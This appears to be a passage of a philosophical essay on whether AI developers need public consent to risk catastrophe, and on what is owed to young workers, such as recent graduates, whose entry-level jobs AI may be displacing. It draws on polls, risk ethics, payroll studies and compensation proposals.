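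Independent polls have mostly asked about AI in general, and their results are more mixed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults online in October 2025 and found that they saw both risks and benefits, without the sharp party divide seen on many other issues. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and had little trust in it, but 51% had used it for "researching topics they are curious about". The Pew Research Center surveyed over 5,000 adults and 1,000 AI experts, and Wiblin discussed the results with Pew's Eileen Yam. The public thought many of the benefits the experts expect were unlikely, so people who build AI can't assume that everyone else would accept what they themselves hope for.

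In the institute's poll, 67% expected somebody to build superhuman AI and 64% objected to building it under current conditions, so at least 31% both expected it and objected to it. Anyone who took their forecast for agreement would mistake them for willing participants.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, said that nobody developing AI had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and added, "We did", though the institute had polled only 2,000 Americans. Even a perfect poll of the whole world couldn't supply consent, because answering a survey doesn't authorise anyone to do anything to the respondent, let alone to other people. Polls are better evidence of refusal. If a company claims that the public has accepted the risks of superintelligence, a poll in which 64% object is a good reason to doubt that claim.

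### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks us to imagine sitting in a taxi with our two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A passenger with 40 years left to live would lose nearly five months of life, on average, to save five minutes, so she would obviously refuse.

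Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who was about to release GPT-5. He points out that nobody knows the odds for an AI model, that far more is at stake, and that the driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three differences mean Altman should be more cautious than the driver. It is doubtful that the second does, because the possible benefits are larger too. If one passenger were bleeding to death, saving five minutes might be worth a 1% risk, and Bostrom's high thresholds depend on gains of that kind. But the driver should still ask the other passengers.

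The absence of a catastrophe after OpenAI released GPT-5 doesn't show that the decision to release it was right. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines an engineer who leaves a bridge unreinforced before a very heavy load crosses it, although it has a 50% chance of collapsing. The load gets across. Hansson observes that most people would still say she acted wrongly, and that a theory that can be used to judge her only afterwards doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

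People have taken a risk with everyone's lives before. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and concluded, in a report Häggström quotes, that this was very unlikely but that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead. The physicists could cite wartime secrecy as a reason for not asking the public, but companies selling AI subscriptions can't.

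### A veto for everyone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how doctors, who once made many decisions for their patients, came to need their informed consent during the twentieth century. A patient's veto is workable because it stops only that patient's treatment, and the surgeon can still operate on others. But nobody can launch superintelligence only for the people who consent to it, because it would change the world for everyone else too.

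Hansson therefore sees a dilemma. If everyone must consent to every risk, you can stop me driving through your town, and I can stop you heating your house with coal. He calls the result a "society of stalemates", in which one objector could also block a sea wall that would protect thousands of people. But if a majority can overrule objectors, the objectors lose the right to opt out, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call this informed consent.

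A rule could require consent only for risks above some threshold. The American philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that anyone could set one in a principled way, since a theory on which stealing a penny violates someone's rights has no obvious reason to ignore a small chance of killing him. Regulators set thresholds anyway, and Hansson reports that the usual proposals treat a risk of death as negligible when it is below one in 100,000 or one in a million. Amodei once put the risk of a catastrophe from AI at between 10% and 25%. Even 10% is 10,000 times the higher of those thresholds, so a builder who accepts that estimate can't dismiss the danger as the kind that every driver imposes on pedestrians.

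The dilemma shows that AI companies can't have a duty to get informed consent from each of eight billion people. It leaves open whether they need some other kind of agreement.

### The parallel with geoengineering

Häggström thinks geoengineering may be the closest parallel to superintelligence. A single country could spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and this might change rainfall in countries that had no part in the decision. In the 2009 Oxford Principles, a group of British academics proposed that researchers notify and consult the people affected and, ideally, get their prior informed consent. They thought a local experiment would need less agreement than a scheme to dim sunlight everywhere.

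In 2021 Harvard scientists planned to test a balloon for geoengineering research above northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, complained that nobody had consulted them and opposed this kind of research altogether. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, and Harvard later ended the project. So people can have a say before a technology exists. But the flight they stopped threatened nobody, and scientists may now know less about whether geoengineering would be safe.

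AI is harder to handle in this way because the research can itself be dangerous. A balloon without particles can't cool the planet, but a company that trains a powerful AI to study it has already built what people are worried about.

### Consent through use and consent in theory

John Locke argued in 1689 that people tacitly consent to obey a country's government even by travelling on its roads. An AI company might similarly argue that hundreds of millions of people consent to AI development by using chatbots. David Hume replied to Locke that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. People who dislike AI are in a worse position, because giving up chatbots wouldn't let them escape its effects. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has agreed, at most, to the company's terms of service,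 not to the risks of whatever it builds next.

Hypothetical consent avoids having to ask everyone. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they would be in it. Rawls thought they would protect themselves against the worst possible position. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever gave them the best prospects on average. Rawls's choosers would probably refuse a 2% risk of extinction in return for centuries of extra life, while Harsanyi's might well accept it. Hansson objects that there is no single rule for dealing with risk that everybody in such a situation would adopt. Before working out whether people would consent to superintelligence, a philosopher has to decide how cautious they are, which is most of what was in dispute.

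### Voters, and people without a vote

Häggström proposes democratic consent instead, through elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who are well informed about it. He says that at present we have neither. Cars and the internet never met this high standard, but voters could demand speed limits after seeing cars kill people, whereas they couldn't correct an extinction. A more attainable standard would be for a legislature to debate the risk openly and give a regulator the power to refuse a licence. Congress has not done this, and its silence does not amount to approval.

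AI companies might reply that Americans elected Trump, who refuses to slow AI down. His election gives him authority to make policy, but few people voted for him because of superintelligence. Democracies impose risks on people who lose a vote, for instance when a council approves a chemical plant. The losers can reasonably accept this if they had a fair hearing, can try to win next time, and can sue if the plant explodes. Superintelligence could permanently take away their ability to win a later vote or sue.

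Americans are about 4% of the world's population. A farmer in Kenya can't vote for members of Congress, and his own parliament can regulate what AI companies sell in Kenya but not what they train in Texas. Governments faced a smaller version of this problem when they began to launch satellites over other countries. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. A Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

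A similar treaty could make the United States or China pay when runaway AI agents damage a hospital's computers in Nairobi. Compensation would not help the farmer if everyone died, so he needs a say in advance about that danger. His government could review the safety evidence and vote on whether developers may proceed. If every government had a veto, Hansson's stalemate would return, but states could decide by weighted majority, as the European Union does for much of its law. Some governments would be outvoted and others don't represent their citizens, but the farmer would still have more influence than he has now.

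### Before and after the risk falls

Scanlon's test, which compares people's objections one at a time, doesn't depend on anyone's vote, so it covers the farmer too. But philosophers disagree about how to apply it to risks. Johann Frick makes the comparison before anyone knows who will be harmed, using what each person can expect. In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of two vaccines. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. With the second, each child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise escapes unharmed. Frick thinks we can justify the second vaccine to every child, because it gives each of them better prospects. But if we compare objections afterwards, about 1,000 children have died, and each has a stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg would have had.

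Judging risks beforehand can disadvantage people who each bear a small part of a large danger. Hansson describes a gas leak in a factory. A repairman could stop it, but would have a 90% chance of dying. Otherwise the managers must release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The repairman has by far the strongest objection in advance, so Frick's approach seems to spare him, even though ten neighbours will die on average. Judging afterwards seems to forbid driving, because someone will die on the roads this year and her objection will outweigh anyone's interest in getting to work on time. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* nevertheless recommends judging afterwards, while Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people live under.

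Judging an AI launch by each person's prospects beforehand doesn't always favour caution. Suppose an early launch gives a dying woman a 10% chance of a cure that would add 30 years to her life, a gain of 3 years on average. A healthy 20-year-old with 60 years ahead of her would get the same medicine in time either way, so the early launch gives her little besides added risk. If it raises the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points, she loses 1.2 years on average, and the dying woman's objection to waiting is stronger than her objection to launching. At 5 points the two objections are equal, and at 10 points the 20-year-old loses 6 years and has the stronger one. Judged after a disaster, the 20-year-old has lost 60 years, twice what the cure could have given the dying woman.

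### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, written in February 2023 while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter", named after the scholar who bargained with the devil, as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. Separately, he once forecast that AI had about a 2% chance of destroying humanity. He says in *On being wrong about AI* that he got this figure, half in jest, by taking the geometric mean of his friends' estimates of 50% and 0.1%.

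A 2% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected 160 million deaths. Aaronson may accept that risk for himself, but someone who cares more about her children than about quantum gravity will set a much lower limit. If several companies could each build superintelligence and each set its own limit on acceptable risk, the company with the highest limit would in effect choose for everyone.

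Häggström adds that people shouldn't apply such a limit to one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude and Gemini. With a chance *p* of disaster at each release, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each release carries a 2% risk, the cumulative risk is 18% after 10 releases and about 51% after 35. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

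The formula applies only if the risks are independent, and they may not be. If the danger depends mainly on some fact that all the models share, such as whether a standard training method makes them trustworthy, ten safe releases are some evidence that the eleventh will be safe too, and the total risk grows more slowly. But later models are also more capable than the earlier, harmless ones, which could make each release riskier than the one before. Either way, a limit on the total risk makes more sense than a limit on each release. Somebody would have to divide the allowed risk among rival companies, which no company can do alone.

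### The people who are waiting

Critics often ask who gave OpenAI the right to release its models. Aaronson replies that nobody gave earlier inventors the right to release the printing press or the car either, and he asks of AI, "by what right does anyone take it away?" A man with motor neurone disease could object more strongly, because he may die as a result of a ban he never agreed to. If launching and waiting both required everyone's consent, neither would be permitted, so anyone who requires consent only for launching has to explain the difference.

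The usual explanation is that it is worse to harm people than to fail to help them. The British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers hurrying to save five people from drowning. They may drive past one person in danger elsewhere, but they may not drive over someone trapped on the road, even though one person dies and five live in both cases. Similarly, a company that launches a lethal AI kills people who would otherwise have lived, whereas a company that never builds it leaves the sick man with the illness he already had.

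This argument works for a company that decides not to build, but less well for a government that bans building. The government is stopping someone else from helping, more like a policeman who holds back a lifeguard. American courts have considered a case of this kind. Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student with cancer, died in 2001 after failing to get experimental drugs that her doctor thought might help. Her father's campaign group sued the Food and Drug Administration, and in 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that dying patients have no constitutional right to unapproved drugs.

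Many people think the court should have sided with the patients, since an untested drug endangers mainly the person who chooses to take it. A sick man who wants someone to launch superintelligence is asking for something that would put everyone at risk, whether or not they agreed to it. The policeman may likewise hold back a lifeguard who would endanger a crowd by driving through it. The man's complaint is also weaker against the 2025 statement than against a ban on all AI, because the signatories want to prohibit only superintelligence. A ban on all AI could take away the software that reads a blind woman's post to her. She already relies on that software, so taking it away is much closer to harming her than withholding superintelligence is to harming the sick man.

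The distinction between harming and not helping has limits, however. If the risk of extinction were one in a trillion and the cure were certain, refusing to build would be very hard to defend. We let ambulances speed through red lights, which endangers pedestrians who haven't agreed to it. Hansson (2003) argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Ambulances meet this condition because any pedestrian may need one and the law punishes reckless drivers.

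AI companies don't currently pass this test. Their owners could make fortunes, while the farmer in Kenya shares the danger with no guarantee of getting the medicine. The companies could come closer by accepting a licence that a regulator could refuse, a limit on the total risk and a binding promise to share the gains. People who want to delay superintelligence should be willing to meet the same standard. They are asking the man with motor neurone disease to make a sacrifice for everyone's safety, so they owe him at least a serious effort to find a treatment without superintelligence, funded by the people the delay protects.

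## Young workers in 2025 and 2026 and who pays for automation

The AI already on sale may be keeping some people from getting their first jobs. Irene Chang, 21, graduated in engineering from Georgia Tech in May 2026. According to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), she had applied for about 450 jobs since the previous September, had about 19 interviews and received no offers. She thinks AI is partly to blame, because it can efficiently do much of a beginner's work. If she is right, other people are profiting from a change that has helped leave her without work, and they may owe her something.

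### The gap among people aged 22 to 25

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by how far a language model could take over their tasks, divided them into five groups, and compared employment in each group since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

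Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people therefore had about 19% fewer jobs in the exposed occupations than if employment there had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but they used a different calculation that adjusts for what was happening at each firm. Older workers show no such gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so there is no sign that AI is destroying jobs across the economy.

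Employers opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Young people's employment has fallen most in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mostly to do tasks for them. Where people use it mostly to help with their own work, as designers of collaborative AI would like, young people's employment has not fallen in the same way. Erik Brynjolfsson's explanation is that models learn from what people have written down, which is also most of what new graduates know, while experienced workers know things that nobody has written down.

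Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Young workers' employment differs by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, but by 9 when the researchers allow for how many people in each occupation have degrees. Graduates may be struggling because the pandemic left them less well prepared, or because AI is good at what universities teach. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 in the government's American Community Survey, which is small enough to be chance.

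Iscenko and Millet (2026) think that blaming AI is a mistake. Another possible explanation is that a sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, made firms cautious about hiring. But occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as building work, tend to be less exposed to AI, and allowing for interest rates hardly changes the gap.

### AI or working from home?

Remote work is a stronger rival explanation. Beginners learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions, which is harder to do from home, and managers find it harder to supervise them remotely. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They found that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Considered separately, exposure to AI and exposure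 to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in junior workers' share of new hires by 2025. When they include both, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero.

Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* adds that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll records, and the 18-point difference fell only to 15. The two teams use different data, and nobody has yet explained the disagreement. Remote work and AI may also both contribute, since a firm that has reorganised a junior job to be done remotely may find it easier to automate.

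Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the summer of 2026, when they thought firms might be using AI enough for its effects to show. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*. That is within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% that TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reports for summers since 2022. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees, even when the count included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

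This is consistent with the payroll study. When a graduate who wanted to be a programmer serves coffee instead, she counts as employed, so employment among young programmers falls without unemployment rising. But the evidence rules out the sudden collapse that some executives predicted for the class of 2026.

European figures conflict too. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that full-time employment of Germans aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. This may be partly because there are fewer people that age, or because they are staying in education longer. The EU agency Eurofound found that hiring in the occupations that use AI most slowed at similar rates for younger and older workers across the Union.

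Employers in several countries have clearly become less willing to hire beginners for office work, but how much of this is due to AI is not well established. The evidence of AI's effect is better for a few trades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of one online marketplace for freelancers, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release.

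### Who gains

AI companies' sales are growing fast, though many of the figures available to outsiders come from leaks. OpenAI's finance chief said that its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had topped $65 billion by the end of July. These figures are not profit, because they don't subtract the enormous sums both companies spend on computing. Nvidia, which sells them chips and has to publish its accounts, reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to late July, more than double the figure a year earlier.

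Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Nobody had invested at the higher valuation.

People who use AI also gain. Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis, another economist, asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. They estimated from the answers that it was worth $97 billion to American users in 2024, many times what those users paid for it. The figure is rough because people are not very good at pricing things they use for little or nothing, but many of the gains clearly go to people who own no shares in AI companies. Chang may be one of them, since a chatbot that improves her application letters is worth something to her, though much less than a job.

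### An example of uncompensated gains

Suppose an accountancy firm usually takes on ten trainees a year at £30,000 each. This year it instead pays £100,000 for software that does their work, which saves it £200,000. Competition forces it to pass half of that saving on to its clients. The software costs its makers £40,000 to provide. The ten people who would have been trainees find shop work at £22,000 each.

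| Who is affected | Gain or loss in the first year |
|---|---|
| Clients, through lower fees | +£100,000 |
| Owners of the accountancy firm | +£100,000 |
| Makers of the software | +£60,000 |
| The ten who would have been trainees | −£80,000 |
| Everyone together | +£180,000 |

The change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, because the winners could pay the ten the £80,000 they lost and still be £180,000 better off. But nobody pays them, and even someone who wanted to would find it hard, because nobody knows who they are. If 500 people applied, each lost a one-in-50 chance of a traineeship. The firm could send every applicant £160, the average loss, but the ten who would have got the traineeships would still each be £7,840 worse off.

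The result also depends on how long the losses last. People who start work in a bad year tend to earn less for years afterwards. Suppose the £8,000 gap in pay shrinks by £800 a year and closes after ten years. Each of the ten then loses £44,000 in total. Together they lose £440,000, more than the £260,000 that the winners gain by doing without one year's trainees. The change now fails the test, even though the gains far exceed the losses in the first year.

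### Lessons from the China shock

Americans recently lived through a change that economists expected to benefit the country as a whole. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports to the United States soared. Americans got cheaper clothes, toys and furniture. The economist David Autor told Persuasion that the United States also lost about 4 million manufacturing jobs over seven years, many of them because of Chinese competition. That is a small share of a workforce of over 150 million, but the losses were concentrated in particular towns, where there was often no other factory to work in.

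In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared areas whose industries faced a lot of Chinese competition with areas whose industries faced little. For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, an area's annual wage income fell by about $549 per adult, while government payments to its residents rose by about $58 per person. So public money replaced only about a tenth of the lost pay, mostly through medical, retirement and disability benefits. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created for people who lost their jobs to imports, accounted for 23 cents of the $58.

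Workers had to petition the government for this assistance and show that trade had contributed to their job losses, and most of the help was for retraining. A similar programme for AI would work even less well, because the cause is harder to show. A factory worker could point to the Chinese product that had replaced hers, but even economists can't tell whether Chang lost her chance because of AI, remote work or bad luck.

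Larger payments would not have repaired all the harm. Autor cites research by his colleague Amy Finkelstein which found that losing manufacturing jobs to trade was associated with more deaths among men below retirement age, while job losses outside manufacturing were not. These men had lost steady, well-paid work that supported a family and gave them standing in the town, and Autor says "you cannot give someone back their injured self-esteem by writing them a check". He thinks most of the factory jobs would have disappeared anyway, but over a couple of decades, and that the government made the shock worse by failing to slow it. Polanyi made much the same argument about enclosure.

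Unlike a fifty-year-old furniture maker, young people who can't find a first job have no old trade to mourn, and they have more time to learn a new one. But they also lose the experience that would have qualified them for a second job, and money can't replace that either.

### Proposals for compensation

Autor now prefers wage insurance to retraining. Under wage insurance, when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one, the government temporarily pays part of the difference. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a small scheme like this for workers over fifty, which paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, found that the scheme got people back to work sooner and roughly paid for itself. Neither wage insurance nor severance pay would help Chang, because she has no previous job, and unemployment benefit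 usually depends on having worked. Most existing protection is for people who lose jobs, but the payroll study suggests that young people are mainly missing out on being hired.

Several proposals would tax AI directly. In 2025 Amodei suggested that AI companies might give the government about 3% of their revenue to redistribute. If the reported sales of OpenAI and Anthropic are right, the two would pay about $4 billion a year. That is about $15 for each American adult, or $10,000 each for 400,000 people who had lost work. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a "robot tax" on companies that replace workers. Such a tax is hard to collect because officials would have to decide which software replaces a worker and which helps one. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, suggest a simpler remedy. They found that the United States taxed labour at more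 than 25% and equipment and software at 10% or less, so a government could discourage needless automation by taxing the two more equally.

A public fund would give people a share in AI companies instead of a share of the tax. In 2021 Altman proposed that large companies contribute shares worth 2.5% of their value each year to a fund for all American adults. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, OpenAI would contribute $35 billion a year, or about $130 per adult. In April 2026 his company also called for a public wealth fund, but didn't specify how much AI companies would contribute. Alaska has had a similar fund, financed by oil revenue, since 1976. It pays every resident a yearly dividend, typically between $1,000 and $2,000, which is welcome but not enough to live on.

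Sanders also wants large companies to give their workers shares and seats on the board. This would help the accountancy firm's staff, who would profit from the software, but not the people the firm no longer hires. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and a charitable foundation received about a quarter of OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025. The founders and the foundation could do a lot of good with this wealth, but they don't have to spend any of it on people who have lost work.

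A government can pay for young people to gain experience. Britain charges a 0.5% levy on employers with wage bills above £3 million and spends the money on training, including apprenticeships. But because the levy is a tax on wages, an employer who replaces staff with software pays less of it.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Binding? | When the help comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers | By law, but the American scheme closed to new groups of workers in 2022 | After the loss |
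| 3% levy on AI revenue | AI companies, and probably their customers | Not yet law | After the loss, unless the government saves the money |
| Public fund | Shareholders of large companies | Not yet law | Before the loss, if it starts early |
| Shares for workers | The company's other shareholders | Not yet law | Before the loss |
| Founders' gifts | The founders | No | When they choose |
| Training levy | Large employers | Yes, in Britain | Before or after |

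Help is usually worth more before the loss than after it. A graduate who gets a subsidised traineeship this year avoids the ten years of lower pay that later compensation would have to cover.

### What builders owe for losses they foresee

AI companies have been warned about job losses. Fairlie and Wu cite Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. They also cite Altman, who says he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Does an AI developer who foresees such losses owe compensation for them, even if the automation would have happened anyway?

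Knowing that your business will reduce someone else's income doesn't by itself mean that you owe them anything. A baker who opens a shop opposite another baker knows that she will take some of his customers, but she owes him nothing for it. *Automation and Its Discontents*, by Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, reports a standard assumption in business ethics that firms may replace workers with machines when it pays, as long as they follow basic procedures such as giving due notice. This makes sense when the workers who are replaced can expect to find other jobs and to benefit from automation elsewhere. If AI took over most of the jobs that beginners can do, beginners could no longer expect this, and due notice would do little for those who had never been hired.

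Those who benefit from automation may owe compensation to the workers it harms, even if the automation was justified or unavoidable. In 1905 the crew of a steamship kept it tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a violent storm, replacing the ropes as they frayed. The waves threw the ship against the dock and caused $500 of damage. The court agreed that casting off would have been foolish and that the ship's owners had done nothing wrong, but it made them pay for the damage because they had saved their ship at the expense of someone else's property.

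A company might object that the dock belonged to somebody, whereas Chang never owned the job she didn't get. That is legally correct, so she can't demand her full salary from OpenAI. She has a better claim to fair opportunities than to any particular job. If AI companies and their customers grow rich while her generation's opportunities shrink, she can reasonably ask for some of the gains to go towards replacing those opportunities.

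Or the company might say that a rival would have caused the same loss. In a 1948 California case, two hunters fired at the same moment and one of them hit a third man in the eye. Nobody could prove whose shot it was, so the court held both responsible rather than let each escape by blaming the other. Legislators could treat AI companies similarly, by charging all of them in proportion to their sales without tracing each graduate's lost job to a particular model. They would have to charge employers too, since an AI company only makes the software, and the accountancy firm decides to stop hiring.

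The claim that AI-driven change is inevitable strengthens the case for taxing AI. People usually defend large profits by saying that the owners created something that wouldn't otherwise exist. A company that says somebody else would have built the same thing within months can't claim much of that credit. It also can't easily argue that a tax would deprive the world of AI, though it can still argue that a high tax in one country would drive the work to another.

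Foresight matters most for deciding when companies should pay. American law makes a coal company post a bond before it opens a surface mine, so that there is money to restore the land even if the company goes bankrupt. AI companies could similarly pay into a fund before most of the losses occur, and get some of the money back if the losses turn out to be small. Amodei's forecast may be wrong, and the evidence so far shows much milder effects than he predicted. But a company that tells investors how much its customers will save on wages can hardly claim that the effect on wages is too uncertain to prepare for.

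### Consumers and future workers

If the government banned the accountancy firm from replacing its trainees, the firm's clients would miss out on £100,000 a year in lower fees, and some might be small shops that can barely afford an accountant. As with the handloom, permanent protection would also leave later generations poorer. Protecting present jobs can therefore be unfair to people who had no part in the decision, including those too young to work.

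A law against dismissals can be particularly unfair to the young. Employers are hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing staff, so the law would protect people who already have jobs and give employers another reason not to hire anyone new.

These objections to freezing jobs don't apply to compensation, which leaves the software in place. If 2,000 clients each pay £50 more a year so that ten people can learn a profession, no client has as strong a complaint, on Scanlon's test, as a trainee would have if she lost that chance.

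Future workers also need someone to train them. Lambert and Schindler warn that if employers keep hiring fewer juniors, there will be fewer experienced people later on. Each firm would rather poach workers its rivals have trained than train beginners itself, so firms may hire fewer trainees than would be best for them as a group. Subsidising traineeships would therefore help future clients as well as the trainees, but the government would waste its money if AI soon did the senior work too.

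### Displaced workers and a ban on advanced AI

Sterri and Skjelbred think unemployment might build support for a long-lasting international ban on advanced AI. They want the ban because they fear advanced AI could end humanity, but they doubt that warnings about extinction will ever move enough people. Unions have millions of members and links with unions abroad, and small businesses might join them. When a machine kills someone, it looks like a fault that engineers can fix, but job losses don't look that way because the makers intended the machine to replace workers.

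Sterri and Skjelbred think this can work only if the losses are sudden and widely felt. If people lose work gradually, governments can placate them with small concessions, and each person may blame herself for not learning the right skills. So they suggest that people who want a ban might, for a time, support faster automation and oppose measures that would soften its effects, such as a basic income. They admit that this is ethically dubious, that mass unemployment might bring authoritarians to power instead, and that the plan might fail if the public found out.

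The last admission is the most damaging. If campaigners secretly blocked a worker's benefits, hoping to make her angry enough to join them, and she lost her house as a result, she would have every reason to be angry with the campaigners. They would be seriously harming her without her consent in order to use her, which is much of what they object to in AI companies. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that people generally accept automation as a permissible way of harming workers, since almost everyone gains from it in the long run. But the campaigners would be hastening automation because it harms workers, and they intend to stop it before those long-run gains arrive.

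The plan also fits the evidence from 2026 poorly. The losses so far are gradual, and they fall on people who have never had the job and so don't belong to its union. A ban on more advanced models wouldn't get Chang hired, because firms would keep the models they already have.

Workers can organise against AI without anyone making their lives worse first. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. The studios agreed not to treat a machine as the author of a script or force writers to use one. The writers wanted a say in how their employers used the technology, not a ban, and they got that say while they still had jobs and could withhold their work.
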